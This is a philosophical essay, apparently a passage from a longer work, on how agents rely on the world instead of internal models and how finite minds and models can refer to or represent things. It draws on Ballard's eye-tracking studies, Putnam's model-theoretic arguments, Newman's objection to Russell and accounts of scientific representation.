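People can also act through this kind of contact. In *Deictic codes for the embodiment of cognition*, Ballard, Hayhoe and colleagues (1997) asked people to copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen as quickly as they could. The pattern, the supply of blocks and the copy were in separate areas of the screen, and the researchers recorded where people looked.

Some people copying a pattern of coloured blocks looked at it as many as 18 times, although anyone can remember two blocks at a time and so should have needed only four looks. Most often they looked at the pattern, picked up a block of the right colour, looked at the pattern again, and put the block down. The first look was apparently for the colour and the second for the position. This took about three seconds per block. Placing a block from memory took half as long, but people rarely did that until the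 last block or two.

Ballard and colleagues think that holding things in memory takes effort, and that people avoid it when they can easily look instead. When they moved the pattern and the copy 70 degrees apart, so that looking took more effort, the number of looks fell from 1.3 to 1.0 per block. If people had been looking to check an unreliable memory, the greater distance should have produced more looks. When all the blocks were the same colour, the number fell to 0.7, because people could remember whole shapes.

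Two commentaries published with the article question how far this generalizes. *Are multiple fixations necessarily deictic?* (1997) suggests that people may look repeatedly because the task is new to them. Epelboim (1997), in *Deictic codes, embodiment of cognition, and the real world*, objects that the experiments neglect meaning, purpose and learning. Both have a point, since nobody had any reason to learn these random patterns, and a bricklayer presumably doesn't look back at the drawing for every brick.

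### The bee I am chasing

Ballard and colleagues compare looking at an object to using a pointer in a computer program. In their example, a video game stores the weight, speed and number of stripes of each bee, and a memory cell labelled "the-bee-chasing-me" holds the address of the nearest bee's record. When another bee becomes the nearest, the program changes only that address. Similarly, moving your eyes changes which object your next action applies to, while the details stay in the object.

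*Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program that plays the video game Pengo, in which a penguin in a maze of ice blocks tries to avoid bees or kill them, which it can do by kicking blocks into them. The program, also called Pengi, represents things by their relation to the player and to what the player is doing. For example, "the-bee-I-am-chasing" may be a different bee from one minute to the next. This is called *deictic* representation, from the Greek for pointing. A conventional program of the time would have given each bee a permanent symbol, such as BEE-34, and kept a model of where each one was.

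*What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) gives an example in which no block is lined up with the bee. If the penguin kicks a certain block to the right, a second block will stop it in line with the bee, and the penguin can then go round and kick it again. A planning program would work out all four steps in advance and then have to keep checking that no bee had disturbed the arrangement. Pengi sees a layout in which the first kick would be useful and goes to kick the block. When the block stops, Pengi sees a block in line with a bee and kicks it, without needing to remember that this was the purpose of the first kick.

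Pylyshyn's indexes and Pengi's representations are both pointers, but an index stays with one individual whatever that individual does, while "the-bee-I-am-chasing" refers to whichever bee currently fills that role. Pointing to a role is an advantage in Pengo, where one bee is as dangerous as another. It would not be enough for a father collecting his daughter from nursery, who needs one particular child.

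### The world as its own model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, turned this approach into a general principle. The best-known mobile robots of the 1960s and 1970s, such as Shakey at the Stanford Research Institute, built a model of their surroundings, planned a route through it, and then moved. Brooks (1991) reports in *Intelligence Without Reason* that they were extremely slow, even with the most powerful computers available and rooms arranged to suit them, and that they spent most of their computing time on perception and building the model. One of them, the Stanford Cart, lost track of its position because shadows moved with the sun.

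Brooks concluded that a complete internal model of the world is impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action. His slogan, in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), was that "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and leaves nothing out, so a robot that senses it often enough has less need to store a copy. Herbert, a robot that Jonathan Connell built in Brooks's laboratory, collected empty drinks cans from people's desks. The part that found a can drove the robot up to it and stopped, without sending the arm any message about the can. The arm started reaching when it detected that the wheels had stopped turning.

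Brooks's claim is easy to overstate, because a robot without a complete model may still have a partial one. More recent theorems imply that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a good deal about how its environment works.

### What people keep from a scene

Experiments on *change blindness*, the failure to notice large changes in a scene, seemed to show that people store very little of what they see. In 1997 Ronald Rensink, Kevin O'Regan and James Clark alternated two versions of a photograph, separated by a brief blank screen, and people often took many seconds to find the difference. In a 1998 study by Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin, a stranger asked pedestrians for directions. Two men then carried a door between the stranger and the pedestrian, and a different stranger took the first one's place while the door blocked the view. About half the pedestrians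 carried on without noticing. O'Regan had already suggested that people use the world as an outside memory, which they consult by looking.

Ballard and colleagues found the same kind of blindness in the block-copying task. While a person's eyes were moving towards the pattern, the experimenters sometimes changed the colour of a block the person had yet to copy. If they did this before the person had picked up the next block, the person looked at the pattern for only about 50 milliseconds longer than usual. If they did it after the block was picked up, when the colour mattered, the look was 129 milliseconds longer. People were still usually unaware of any change. They found a neighbouring block in the pattern that matched the one they were holding, and put theirs in the corresponding place.

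The extra 129 milliseconds means something in these people registered a change they did not notice. Failing to notice a change is therefore weak evidence that a person has stored nothing, since noticing also requires comparing the old scene with the new one. In 2002 Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson tested memory more directly. They waited until a viewer had looked at an object in a picture of a natural scene and moved on, then rotated the object or replaced it with another of the same kind. Viewers often detected these changes, sometimes only when they looked back at the object. In later memory tests, they could usually tell the original object from a similar one.

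So people store much more of a scene than change blindness suggests, at least for the objects they have looked at. The block-copying results fit this if people can store such details but prefer to look again when the details are in plain view.

### When looking again is not enough

An agent can see a thing clearly and still not know what to do with it. Ballard and colleagues describe a simulated robot that had to pick up a green block with a blue one on top of it. It needed to move the blue block to the table and then go back for the green one. But when it looked at a blue block, it could not tell whether it still had to move that block or had just put it down. A second pointer, which could stay on one block while the robot looked at another, solved the problem. More pointers let an agent do more, and three are enough to copy a tower of any height, but each one takes up a little memory.

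A perceiver needs more than a pointer to keep track of something absent. Agre and Chapman gave three people brief spoken directions from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away. The directions mentioned a hill but not a detour round a fence or a missing street sign, and all three still arrived. They could not see the hill when they set out, so they had to remember a description of it. The description could be very short because only one hill was in sight by the time they needed it.

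The future is harder to keep track of because perceivers cannot look at it. Pengi can tell where a block will stop because whatever will stop it is already on the screen. A driver approaching ice has to predict how the car will behave, because waiting to find out would leave too little time to react. Agre and Chapman accept that a harder version of Pengo might require a plan, and that most human activities involve more remembering than playing Pengo does.

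People can't look again at something that has gone. A witness to a hit-and-run may keep her eyes on the car until it turns the corner, but if she didn't notice its colour or number plate, she can tell the police only which way it went.

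## Can a finite mind refer to what exceeds its descriptions?

The witness can refer to the car, though she can hardly describe it, because she saw it. Nobody has seen the number seven, so people seem to have only descriptions to rely on when they refer to numbers. There are infinitely many numbers, but any description a person can give is finite. Logicians have worked out what such descriptions can and cannot determine.

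### Numbers larger than every number

The natural numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Mathematicians usually describe them with the Peano axioms, which give each number a successor (the next number), set rules for adding and multiplying, and include a principle of induction. By that principle, if 0 has a property, and the successor of every number with the property also has it, then every number has it. First-order logic, the standard logic of modern mathematics, allows generalizations about numbers but not about sets or properties of numbers. First-order arithmetic therefore needs a separate induction axiom for each property that a formula can express, and a finite rule generates these axioms.

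In logic, a *model* of a set of axioms is any structure in which they are all true, which is a different use of the word from "world model". The ordinary numbers are not the only model of the axioms of arithmetic. To prove this, logicians introduce a new name, *c*, and add the axioms *c* > 0, *c* > 1, *c* > 2 and so on without end. No ordinary number could be *c*, because none is greater than all the others. But any finite selection from the enlarged list contains only finitely many of the new axioms. If the largest number in them is 1,000, the ordinary numbers satisfy the selection when *c* stands for 1,001. The compactness theorem states that if every finite selection from a list of first-order sentences has a model, so does the whole list. Some structure therefore satisfies all the axioms, and in it *c* is greater than every ordinary number.

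The theorem holds because proofs are finite. Gödel showed that one can derive a contradiction from any list of first-order sentences that has no model. The derivation uses only finitely many of those sentences, so that finite set has no model either.

Such structures, called *non-standard models*, contain many extra numbers besides *c*. Every number has a successor, so there is a *c* + 1, and every number except 0 has a predecessor, so there is a *c* − 1. That predecessor must be infinitely large too, because if it were 1,000, *c* would be 1,001. So there is no smallest infinitely large number. Even if our axioms included every first-order truth about the ordinary numbers, a list that no computer could generate, the same steps would lead to a model with infinitely large numbers.

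We cannot add an axiom that counting up from 0 eventually reaches every number, because no first-order sentence can express this. If one did, we could put it on the list with the axioms about *c*, and the ordinary numbers would still satisfy every finite selection from the list. By compactness, there would be a structure in which counting eventually reaches *c*, which is impossible because *c* is greater than everything that counting reaches.

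A first-order description of an infinite collection does not even fix the collection's size. An infinite collection is *countable* if a list with a first member, a second, a third and so on eventually reaches everything in it. The natural numbers are countable, but Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers, which correspond to the points on a continuous line, are not. According to the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, any first-order theory with a finite or countable vocabulary and an infinite model has a countable model and models of every larger infinite size.

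Cantor's result is a theorem of set theory, so if set theory has a model, it has a countable model in which the sentence "the real numbers are uncountable" is true. Thoralf Skolem pointed this out in 1922 and explained why it is not a contradiction. The sentence means that no pairing matches the real numbers with the natural numbers. The countable model contains no such pairing, so the sentence is true there, even though a pairing of the model's real numbers with its natural numbers exists outside the model.

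Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, argues that the rest of science would not rule out the countable model. Even if we added the result of every measurement anyone could make, each to any finite precision, there would be only countably many results, and a countable model could match them all. Someone might reply that they simply understand what "uncountable" means. Putnam asks what this understanding consists of beyond their use of the word, which the countable model already fits.

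He also gives an example in which the choice of model affects what is true. Gödel came to believe that some sets are not "constructible", which means that a certain step-by-step procedure never produces them. Putnam proves that "all sets are constructible" is true in some model that agrees with the usual axioms and with every measurement, even if the measurements themselves form a set that is not really constructible. If only axioms and measurements gave the word "set" its meaning, nothing would make Gödel's belief true rather than false. The mathematics has had critics, notably Timothy Bays, but Button's *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments* largely defends Putnam against him.

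### Shuffling Ajax, Betty and Chad

These results depend on infinite collections, but Putnam's *permutation argument* works with just three things. Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, illustrates it with Ajax and Betty, who are cats, and Chad, who is not. Suppose Chad is a dog who chases Betty, and these three are the only things in the world. We can then shift every reference by one, so that whatever referred to Ajax now refers to Betty, whatever referred to Betty refers to Chad, and whatever referred to Chad refers to Ajax.

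| Expression | Usual reference | Shuffled reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Ajax" | Ajax | Betty |
| "Betty" | Betty | Chad |
| "Chad" | Chad | Ajax |
| "is a cat" | Ajax and Betty | Betty and Chad |
| "chases" | Chad to Betty | Ajax to Chad |

On the shuffled reading, "Ajax is a cat" is about Betty, and it is true because "is a cat" now applies to Betty. "Chad is a cat" is about Ajax and is still false. "Chad chases Betty" is true because "chases" now relates Ajax to Chad. Sentences with "every" and "some" also keep their truth values, since the shuffle neither adds nor removes anything.

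Let π be any rearrangement of the objects in the world. If a name used to refer to *a*, let it refer to π(*a*), and if a predicate used to apply to *a*, let it apply to π(*a*). The predicate then applies to the name's new referent exactly when it applied to the old one, and sentences keep their truth values. So even someone who knew the truth value of every sentence in a language could not work out from this alone what its words refer to.

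A speaker presumably knows both which sentences are true and in what circumstances they would be true. Putnam answered by shuffling the objects in each possible situation separately, which leaves every sentence true in the same situations as before. Vann McGee objected that a name such as "Ajax" should refer to the same animal in every situation where that animal exists, which rules out many of the shuffles.

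In *Realism and Reason* (1977), Putnam argues against what he calls metaphysical realism, on which even an ideal theory might be false. He considers a theory that is consistent, elegant and in agreement with every observation. If the world contains infinitely many things, the theory has a model with exactly as many. Each thing in the model can then be paired with a thing in the world, and if the theory's words are taken to refer to the paired things, the theory is true of the world. A realist will object that the words were not intended to refer to those things, and Putnam asks what makes this interpretation wrong. He thought that metaphysical realists were committed to saying that reference is this indeterminate, and that this refuted them. He did not believe it himself, as PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* notes.

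### Newman's objection

Nearly fifty years earlier, the mathematician Max Newman had used much the same reasoning against Bertrand Russell, as *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis, 1984) points out. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell held that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions, meaning how the causes of our sensations are arranged and not what they are like in themselves. For example, whatever makes us hear notes of different pitch must vary in some way that corresponds to pitch.

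*Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) begins by defining "structure" precisely. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members so that two things in one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. For example, if we draw a dot for each person at a party and a line between the dots of any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the party.

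If we know only that *some* relation among the unperceived things has a given structure, we know almost nothing about them. A relation, as Russell defined it, can be any set of pairs, so any collection with the right number of members has a relation with that structure. We could fit an accurate street map of Leeds to a pile of gravel by assigning a different pebble to each junction and calling two pebbles "connected" whenever a street joins their junctions. We can learn about Leeds from the map because we know that its lines stand for streets. Without knowing what the lines stand for, we could learn only that Leeds contains at least as many things as the map has junctions.

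Newman argued that the problem remains even if we exclude invented relations such as "connected" and count only real ones. He took four things named *a*, α, β and γ, and a structure in which *a* is related to each of the others and no other pair is related. We could invent a relation that holds between just those pairs, but "has a name from a different alphabet" is a genuine relation with the same structure. The realist could insist on *important* relations instead, but then importance would have to be a basic feature of the world, which Newman thought absurd. He concluded that we must directly grasp at least one relation, such as two events being next to each other in space and time.

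Most readers have taken Russell's reply to Newman, a letter of 24 April 1928, as a concession. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the printed text is missing a crucial "not". Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, defends Russell's view itself, arguing that Newman has not shown that structural knowledge is uninformative. Newman's objection still seems decisive against anyone who claims to know only structure, but it does not apply to someone who can say which relation has the structure.

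### Is a causal theory "just more theory"?

An obvious answer to the permutation argument is that cats cause people to say "cat", while a shuffled interpretation might assign the word to a jumble of objects from all over the universe. Putnam foresaw this and replied that a causal theory of reference is just more theory. We can shuffle what its words refer to, including "causes", along with everything else. The sentence "Cats cause people to say 'cat'" remains true, even if its words now refer to strange things.

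Lewis, developing a point of Michael Devitt's, replies that Putnam has misunderstood the causal theorist's proposal. Under that proposal, words refer to what actually stands in the right causal relation to them, not to whatever makes the theory of causation come out true. The relation holds regardless of what anyone means by "cause". Lewis concedes that a challenger can keep asking how the words in each answer get their reference, and that the challenger wins the debate under those rules, but the answer may still be correct.

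Lewis thinks the deeper mistake is to suppose that people make their words refer by deciding what they should refer to. The police could stipulate what "Jack the Ripper" refers to because words such as "murders" already referred to something. If a whole language got its reference this way, its words would refer to whatever made its speakers' total theory true, and almost any world would contain something suitable. Lewis compares this to a man who says that anyone offering a counterexample to his theory must have misinterpreted him, because he intended there to be no counterexamples.

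Lewis is right about the logic of the reply, but a causal constraint has limits. Button notes that it is hard to say what counts as the appropriate causal connection, the difficulty that arose earlier with naming the cat Nana. And numbers, as most philosophers conceive of them, do not cause anything. Someone could therefore change which numbers our number words refer to, while our words for cats still refer to the same cats, without breaking any causal connection.

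### The joints of nature

Lewis prefers a different constraint, which he credits to G. H. Merrill. Other things being equal, the right interpretation of a language assigns its words the most natural referents, meaning those whose boundaries reflect real similarities and differences in nature. Most collections of things are miscellaneous and so are poor candidates for reference. Lewis's example is an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe.

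Naturalness is a matter of degree. Silver things form a more natural class than metal things, and metal things a more natural class than green things. Grue things form a still less natural class. Philosophers invented the word *grue* to apply to green things first examined before a certain date and to blue things that were not. Words can still have unnatural referents, since philosophers do talk about grue things. Lewis thinks the right interpretation balances the naturalness of the referents against the truth of what speakers believe. On his view, an ideal theory may therefore be false, because the only interpretations that make it true may assign its words referents that are too unnatural.

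This also lets Lewis answer Newman, but only by accepting what Newman found absurd, that some relations are privileged in the world itself. Button objects that nothing guarantees a single best set of natural properties. Two different sets might each be enough to describe the world completely, and it is unclear how we could find out which was more natural. The constraint has some independent appeal, since nobody teaching a child the word "cat" worries that she will apply it to cats and left shoes. But this might be a fact about how children learn, which would not require the world itself to privilege any properties.

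### All the sets there are

Numbers may need a different solution. Second-order logic can generalize about sets of numbers, so a single axiom can apply induction to every such set. Dedekind proved in 1888 that this is enough to exclude the infinitely large numbers. The set of everything that counting up from 0 eventually reaches contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, so by induction it contains every number, which excludes *c*. First-order induction cannot exclude *c*, because no formula defines that set in a non-standard model.

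Dedekind's theorem shows that second-order arithmetic is *categorical*, meaning that all its models have the same structure. The proof assumes that "every set" covers every set. But the second-order axioms also have Henkin models, in which "every set" covers only some of the sets, and some of these models contain infinitely large numbers. The question of what rules out a non-standard reading of "number" therefore also arises for "every set".

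Charles Parsons and others have defended a version called *internal categoricity*, which does not mention models. Suppose two people have each learned to count, and each is willing to apply induction to any property either can express, including properties stated in the other's vocabulary. They pair the first person's 0 with the second's, and pair successors with successors. The first person's 0 has a partner, and if one of her numbers has a partner, so does the next. By induction, all her numbers have partners. The same reasoning in the other direction shows that all his do too, so neither can have numbers that the other lacks.

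This argument gives the two people good reason to think they mean the same thing by "number". A sceptic could still interpret both vocabularies together so that both people's numbers include the same infinitely large ones. But it is hard to see what the worry is, because the two people cannot express how this possibility differs from the ordinary one. The sceptic also has to use "finitely many" in its ordinary sense to describe a non-standard model.

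None of this stops the permutation argument, since shuffling the numbers leaves their structure unchanged. For numbers, indeterminate reference may not matter. The complex numbers include two square roots of −1, *i* and −*i*, and exchanging them throughout preserves every truth about addition and multiplication. Nothing in the algebra determines which of the two "*i*" refers to, and this causes mathematicians no trouble. It would matter a great deal if a father's use of his daughter's name did not determine which child he meant, but he has a causal connection with his daughter that can fix the reference.

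### Touching the mountain

René Descartes thought that a finite mind could have an idea of something infinitely greater than itself. In a letter to Marin Mersenne in 1630, he compared knowing God to touching a mountain. We can put our hands on a mountain, but we cannot put our arms round it as we could round a tree. Similarly, he thought we can know something by touching it in thought, but to *comprehend* it we would have to embrace it.

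In the Third Meditation (1641), Descartes used his idea of an infinite being to argue that God exists. He held that an idea's cause must be at least as great as what the idea represents. Because he was finite, he concluded that the idea must have come from an infinite being and not from himself. He denied that he had formed it by taking away the limits of finite things. To recognize that he was limited, he argued, he must already have had the idea of something more perfect to compare himself with.

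Pierre Gassendi objected that people form the idea of the infinite by enlarging what they find in finite things. Arithmetic seems to support him. A child who learns that every number has a successor has begun to think about an infinite series, without needing an infinite cause for the thought. But non-standard models of arithmetic show that the child's rule alone does not determine which series she is thinking about. Descartes's distinction between touching and embracing holds even if his proof fails, and Emmanuel Levinas later applied it to how we encounter other people.

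### Could there be truths we could never conceive?

Descartes had an idea of something he could not fully grasp, but Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that there may be aspects of reality of which humans could never form any idea. He pointed out that some people cannot conceive of things that others know about. Someone with a permanent mental age of nine, for example, could never understand Gödel's theorem or general relativity, and more intelligent beings might understand things that we never could. Nagel added that his argument does not depend on such beings existing, because what they would have understood would still be true.

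Donald Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that we cannot make sense of a way of thinking wholly beyond our own. Such a way of thinking would need a language that was largely true but impossible to translate into ours. But our best account of truth, which Davidson took from the logician Alfred Tarski, relies on translation. For example, we explain truth in German through statements such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white", where the second half translates the German sentence. Davidson concluded that if translation is impossible, we cannot understand what it would mean for the language to be true, and we would have little reason to regard the sounds as a language.

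He thinks partial failures of translation are little better as evidence that someone has different concepts from ours. We can work out what her words mean only if we assume that most of her beliefs are true by our standards. When one of her sentences then seems odd, nothing settles whether she has different concepts or the same concepts and different beliefs.

Nagel replied that Davidson's argument makes what exists depend on what we can think, which he regarded as a form of idealism. He said that our general concept of what is real does not require that we be able to understand everything real. Suppose everyone had a permanent mental age of nine, and one of them wondered whether there were truths that none of them could ever grasp. There would be such truths, and another of them who used Davidson's argument to show that the suggestion made no sense would be mistaken.

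A defender of Davidson can say that Nagel can describe this case only because he knows what the nine-year-olds are missing, and that nobody can do the same for us. That is true, but it shows only that we cannot give examples of what we are missing. People can speak in general about things they cannot single out, as mathematicians do with real numbers. The language of arithmetic has only countably many formulas, so no formula in it defines most real numbers. A richer language would define some of these but still leave out most. Yet mathematicians prove theorems about all real numbers, including those that none of their formulas define.

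Davidson's argument is stronger when someone claims to have found a mind whose way of thinking can't be translated, because any evidence that it was thinking would also be a start on a translation. The argument does not apply to facts nobody has ever thought about, and Nagel's position depends only on facts of that kind.

### The paramecium's question

Nagel argued that such truths are possible. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, argues that they are likely. Brains use a great deal of energy, so natural selection should give a species little more intelligence than it needs. If fully understanding physical reality requires an ability that did not help our ancestors survive, we probably lack it. Wolpert also makes a rough statistical argument that, since no other species on earth has ever been able to understand reality fully, we should expect the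 same of humans, the one species we cannot assess from outside.

Wolpert's most original argument starts from the form of human mathematics, in which every proof is a finite sequence of statements and every statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. Human language has the same form, and it developed for purposes such as talking round a campfire. He finds it suspicious that this is also the form needed to describe everything that exists. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot conceive of a question, let alone an answer, and he asks whether there are equally basic tools of thought that we cannot conceive of.

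Wolpert distinguishes this from ordinary ignorance. Nobody will ever know how many cells a particular dinosaur had, but anyone can understand the question. He also distinguishes it from Gödel's unprovable truths, because mathematicians can describe those limits exactly. Mathematicians have studied logics with infinitely long sentences, but their textbooks use only finite ones. Wolpert says such work can only point at what it describes, which is close to Descartes's idea of touching without embracing.

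Wolpert admits that much of this is speculative. The statistical argument treats humans as one more sample from the same population as other species, even though our differences from them are what let us ask the question. Particle physics is a conspicuous exception to the evolutionary argument, since people can do it although it was no use on the savanna. Wolpert suggests that culture and technology have extended people's original abilities, perhaps without adding any of a new kind. The comparison with the paramecium may also be misleading, because a person with enough paper and time can carry out the steps of any computer program, which no paramecium can do. That ability would not help if reality contained something no program could capture, but Wolpert offers no evidence that it does.

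His argument also applies to itself, since his essay is a finite string of symbols too. He replies that mathematicians trust their theorems even though Gödel showed they cannot prove their own axioms consistent. This is a fair answer to someone who rejects the essay merely because it might be incomplete, but it gives no reason to accept the essay's conclusion.

He ends by suggesting ways people might find out more, such as building a computer more powerful than any Turing machine (the standard mathematical idealization of a computer) or making contact with extraterrestrials. He also expects that within 50 to 100 years humans will have created successors, either living things or networks of AI systems, that can conceive of more than we can, and he proposes that we ask them. If their answer involved a concept we could never have, they could not explain it to us, but they might be able to tell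 us that it exists, just as an adult can tell a nine-year-old that there is more to gravity than things falling down.

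## How can an incomplete or false model be accurate?

Isaac Newton's theory of gravity, in which the sun pulls on the earth, is false. Albert Einstein's theory replaced it more than a century ago, but engineers still rely on Newton's for nearly everything they build. Other models, such as street maps, are incomplete, and many are both incomplete and false. To explain how such models can be accurate, philosophers of science first had to explain how a model represents anything.

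### A line with four stations

A model might represent its target by sharing its structure. A *structural correspondence* is a mapping that pairs parts of a model with parts of its target and preserves chosen relations between them. For example, a map might show the four stations on a railway line as four evenly spaced dots.

| Station | Distance along the line | Position of its dot |
|---|---|---|
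| Ashby | 0 km | 0 cm |
| Brook | 1 km | 2 cm |
| Castle | 5 km | 4 cm |
| Dene | 6 km | 6 cm |

The mapping from dots to stations preserves order. In all six pairs of dots, the dot on the left stands for the station that comes earlier on the line, so a passenger leaving Ashby can tell from the map that Castle is the second stop. The mapping does not preserve distance. The dots for Ashby and Brook are 2 cm apart, as are the dots for Brook and Castle, but on the actual line Castle is four times as far from Brook as Ashby is.

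Mathematicians call two things *isomorphic* if they have the same structure in Newman's sense, meaning that we can pair off all their parts in a way that preserves every relation we're considering. The map is isomorphic to the line if we consider only order, but not if we also consider distance.

### Why the line is not a picture of the map

Corresponding to the line is not enough to make the map represent it. Nelson Goodman argued that resemblance runs both ways and representation usually doesn't. The line has the same order as the map, for example, but does not represent the map. Everything also resembles itself, though very few things represent themselves.

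Correspondences are also too easy to find. Newman showed that if we can invent relations freely, any collection of the right size will have the structure we want. Even without inventing any, we often find the same structure in unconnected things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) gives the example of a pendulum and a certain kind of electric circuit, which obey the same equations. It also gives the example of curved geometries, which mathematicians studied long before Einstein used them. If shared structure were enough for representation, Bernhard Riemann would have discovered general relativity. Putnam made a similar point about resemblance in general. If an ant happens to leave a trail in the sand that looks like Winston Churchill, it has not drawn a picture of Churchill, whom it has never seen.

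The most serious problem is that a map can represent a line incorrectly. Suppose the printer swaps the labels for Brook and Castle, so that the map shows the stations in the wrong order. A passenger who gets off at the wrong station as a result can fairly complain that it is a bad map of this line. But if the map could represent the line only by preserving its order, the misprinted map would not be a map of this line at all.

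### Similar in what respects?

Ronald Giere kept the idea of resemblance but used it only to explain a model's accuracy. On his account, a person uses a model to represent part of the world for some purpose, and hypothesizes that the two are similar in stated respects and to stated degrees. The person's use of the model determines what it is about, and the model is accurate if the hypothesis is true.

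The respects in which a model is similar to its target have to be stated, because any two things are similar in some way. *Scientific Representation* (Nguyen and Frigg, 2022) gives the example of a mug and a dog, which are similar in that both are in East London. It also shows how the same model can be accurate under one hypothesis and inaccurate under another. Ptolemy's model of the heavens, in which the planets circle the earth, is accurate if the hypothesis is only about where the planets appear in the sky, but inaccurate if it is also about their orbits.

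On Giere's account, a map with a misprint can still represent the line, because a false hypothesis about the line is still about the line. The account also explains how an incomplete model can be accurate. If someone claims only that the railway map is similar to the line in the order of its stations, the even spacing of the dots is not an error.

Mauricio Suárez doubts that similarity or any other single relation is common to all representations. He gives two conditions for a model to represent a target. First, the model's "representational force" must point to the target, which roughly means that its users take it to stand for the target. Second, the model must allow competent, informed users to draw specific conclusions about the target. Those conclusions may be false, so a model can misrepresent its target. Suárez deliberately adds no further conditions, and he compares his view to theories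 of truth on which there is little to say about truth in general.

Gabriele Contessa complained that this does not explain how users get from the model to their conclusions, and the complaint seems fair. Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen pointed out that someone at dinner can make a salt shaker stand for Madagascar just by saying so. The shaker would then represent Madagascar, but nobody could learn anything about the island by examining the shaker. An account of scientific models should explain why they are more informative than the shaker.

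### Towing a model ship

Nguyen and Frigg's explanation is that a model comes with a *key*, which translates its features into claims about the target. They call their account DEKI, after its four parts. The model *denotes*, or stands for, a target. It *exemplifies* certain features, meaning that it has them and draws attention to them. A paint sample exemplifies its colour but not its rectangular shape. The *key* converts these features into others, which may be quite different, and the user *imputes* those to the target.

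Their main example is a shipbuilder who wants to know how much resistance a ship, the *SS Monterey*, will meet at a certain speed. She tows a 1:100 scale model through a tank. The obvious method would be to tow it at the ship's intended speed and multiply the resistance by 100, but this would give a badly wrong answer. William Froude worked out a better method in the nineteenth century. He divided the resistance into two parts, friction with the water and the force needed to make waves:

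R = R_friction + R_wave

Froude dragged planks with different surfaces through a tank at Torquay and found a formula for the friction. The shipbuilder can therefore subtract friction from the model's measured total resistance to get its wave resistance. The model makes the same pattern of waves as the ship only if the ship's speed is the model's speed multiplied by the square root of the scale, so a model towed at 1 metre per second corresponds to a ship moving at √100 = 10 metres per second. At these speeds, wave resistance grows with the cube of the scale, so 0.3 newtons on the model corresponds to 0.3 × 100³ = 300,000 newtons on the ship. Multiplying by 100 would give only 30 newtons.

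The model is informative partly because it moves at a different speed from the ship. A defender of similarity can reply that the speeds differ only so that the wave patterns will match, and that the hulls have the same shape. Nguyen and Frigg accept this but point out that the shipbuilder needs the scaling rules to draw conclusions, because knowing only that the shapes and waves are similar is not enough. Some keys do not involve resemblance. On the London Underground map, light blue stands for the Victoria line purely by convention.

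One objection is that a clever enough key would make any model accurate. For example, we could read every claim in a flat-earth atlas as a claim about a globe. Jared Millson and Mark Risjord have argued along these lines that DEKI does not distinguish justified conclusions from unjustified ones. I think the answer to this objection has to come from outside the definition.

Froude tested his rules on planks and hulls before anyone relied on them. But someone who adjusts the key until the atlas gives the right shape for the earth must already know that shape.

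### Models that nobody drew

The maker of a map or model ship can explain what it represents, but nobody explains what the models in people's heads represent. If people needed an explanation to understand such a model, they would need another to understand the explanation.

*Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling* (Pesonen, 2026), a draft, applies Suárez's approach to the mind. On this view, called pragmatist inferentialism, a mental model represents whatever parts of a situation it helps someone draw conclusions about while pursuing a goal. People acquire these models through dealings with the world rather than by stipulation. Someone who starts a new job, for example, gradually learns what tends to follow from what, and the brain reuses the resulting model when it detects similar circumstances. If the model's predictions keep failing, the brain switches to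 another model or builds a new one.

Pesonen treats accuracy as a measure of how adequate a model is in its context, and denies that a mental model needs truth conditions or a definite reference. This fits psychological evidence that people's concepts shift with the situation. But distinguishing accuracy from adequacy helps explain why a model that has worked can later fail. Suppose a commuter believes her train is scheduled for 8.10. It is scheduled for 8.05 but has always left five minutes late, so she has never missed it. Her belief is adequate for catching the train, but it is false, which explains why she will miss it on the first day it leaves on time.

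Many philosophers explain such mistakes by appealing to *function*, an approach known as teleosemantics. A frog snaps its tongue at flies, but also at small dark pellets flicked past it by an experimenter. Frogs have the brain signal behind this response because it helped their ancestors catch food. On this view, the signal is therefore mistaken when a pellet sets it off, much as a heart that fails to pump is defective. If the signal instead meant whatever sets it off, it would mean "fly or pellet" and could never be wrong. A well-known difficulty is that the frog's evolutionary history does not clearly settle whether the signal means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing".

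Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines function with structural correspondence. Shea begins with task functions, his term for outcomes that a system produces reliably in varied circumstances and that natural selection, learning or a similar process has stabilized because of their effects. He then asks which relations between the system's internal states and the world explain how it achieves those outcomes. Those relations determine what the states represent.

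One of his examples is the rat's *place cells*, brain cells that each fire mainly when the rat is in a particular spot. When a rat is resting, cells for neighbouring spots often fire one after another, and there is evidence that rats use these sequences to work out routes. How strongly two cells tend to fire together corresponds to how close their places are. Newman's trick would yield countless other correspondences between the cells and the places, but the rat's brain does not use them to find its way, so they don't explain how it gets to food. If two cells came to fire together although their places were far apart, the rat might set off on a route that didn't exist. Its map would be wrong, because the correspondence it uses to get to food would not hold for those two places.

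Shea's account explains how a representation can be wrong without anyone having said what it stands for, but some difficulties remain. What a state represents is still partly indeterminate in simple animals such as the frog, and a creature that came into existence by chance a moment ago would have no history to give its states a function.

### False on purpose

A rat's false map is a defect, but scientists often put falsehoods into their models deliberately. Philosophers call these *idealizations*. For example, Boyle's law states that halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. A simple model explains this by treating the molecules as points that never collide with one another, although real molecules take up room and collide constantly. In half the space, molecules moving at the same speeds hit each patch of wall twice as often, so they press on it twice as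 hard.

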